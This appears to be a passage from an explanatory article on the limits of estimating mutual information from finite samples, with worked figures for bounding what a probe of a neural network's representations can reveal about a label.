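The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. A variable such as a news article has an enormous number of possible values. We can build a second distribution that keeps the most common values, about $N^2$ of them, and replaces all the rarer ones with a similar number of equally likely values. In a sample of size $N$, the rare values almost never repeat under either distribution, so the pattern of repetitions looks the same. But the second distribution has an entropy of only about $2\ln N$ nats plus a constant. A method that avoids overestimating on the second distribution must give a small number there, and it must also give a small number on the first because it can't distinguish the two.

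Better hyperparameters don't remove the limit. McAllester and Stratos tuned several estimators using the true value, which researchers normally don't have. When that value was 106 nats and each training step used 128 samples, the best of the established methods reached 62. Their own method, which subtracts one cross-entropy from another, reached 104, but its estimates aren't guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

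Probing is a milder case because a label with few classes has little entropy. The information about 45 parts of speech can't exceed 5.5 bits, while the theorem's limit is already 18 bits at 50 samples. The label entropy is also known or easy to estimate, so only one cross-entropy has to come from a trained model. If a probe's loss can't exceed $F$, its true cross-entropy is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

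of its average over $N$ test examples with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the planted bit, a researcher could prevent the probe from giving either label a probability below 1%, which limits the loss to 6.64 bits. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.09 bits. An estimate of 0.53 bits then guarantees at least 0.44 bits of mutual information, however the researcher trained the probe, as long as the test data played no part in choosing it.

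### Why no grid can show that information is absent

There is no matching guarantee in the other direction. Suppose every representation in a dataset is unique and the labels are binary and balanced. If each label comes from a coin flipped for that example, the representation contains no information about the label. If the labels instead come from a table, filled in beforehand by flipping a coin for every possible representation, then the representation determines the label and the mutual information is 1 bit.

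Without the table, a sample looks like fair coin flips in both cases. If a procedure correctly reports "no information" 95% of the time in the first case, it must also report "no information" 95% of the time in the second, averaged over all possible tables, so for at least one table it is wrong at least 95% of the time. This applies to a grid of any size and to any other method that uses a finite sample.

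Real networks don't store labels in random tables, but less extreme encodings cause the same difficulty. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that no general method can recover information held in details too fine for the sample to resolve. McAllester and Stratos likewise say we can't rule out that a much stronger model would greatly reduce the loss.

An estimate can level off below the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues used a frozen, pretrained network to process pairs of photographs of the same class of object, then estimated the information the two photographs share. The estimate levelled off at about 4 bits for 100 classes, and they treat this as an empirical upper limit. But processing can remove information and can't add it, so the original images may share more.

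A researcher can set an upper limit on usable information when the probe family is small. For an unregularised linear probe trained to its minimum loss, on average the training estimate is too high and the held-out estimate is too low. With 10,000 examples of the planted bit, the two estimates are about 0.59 and 0.47 bits, and the true value is 0.531. If the bit is a product of two coordinates, the estimates are about 0.06 and −0.06 bits, which is good evidence that a linear probe can use almost none of it.

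To show that the mutual information itself is zero, a researcher needs to know how the representation was produced. For example, if someone flips a coin after a network has finished processing a sentence, and nothing in the sentence affects the coin, the researcher can conclude without a probe that the representation contains no information about the result.
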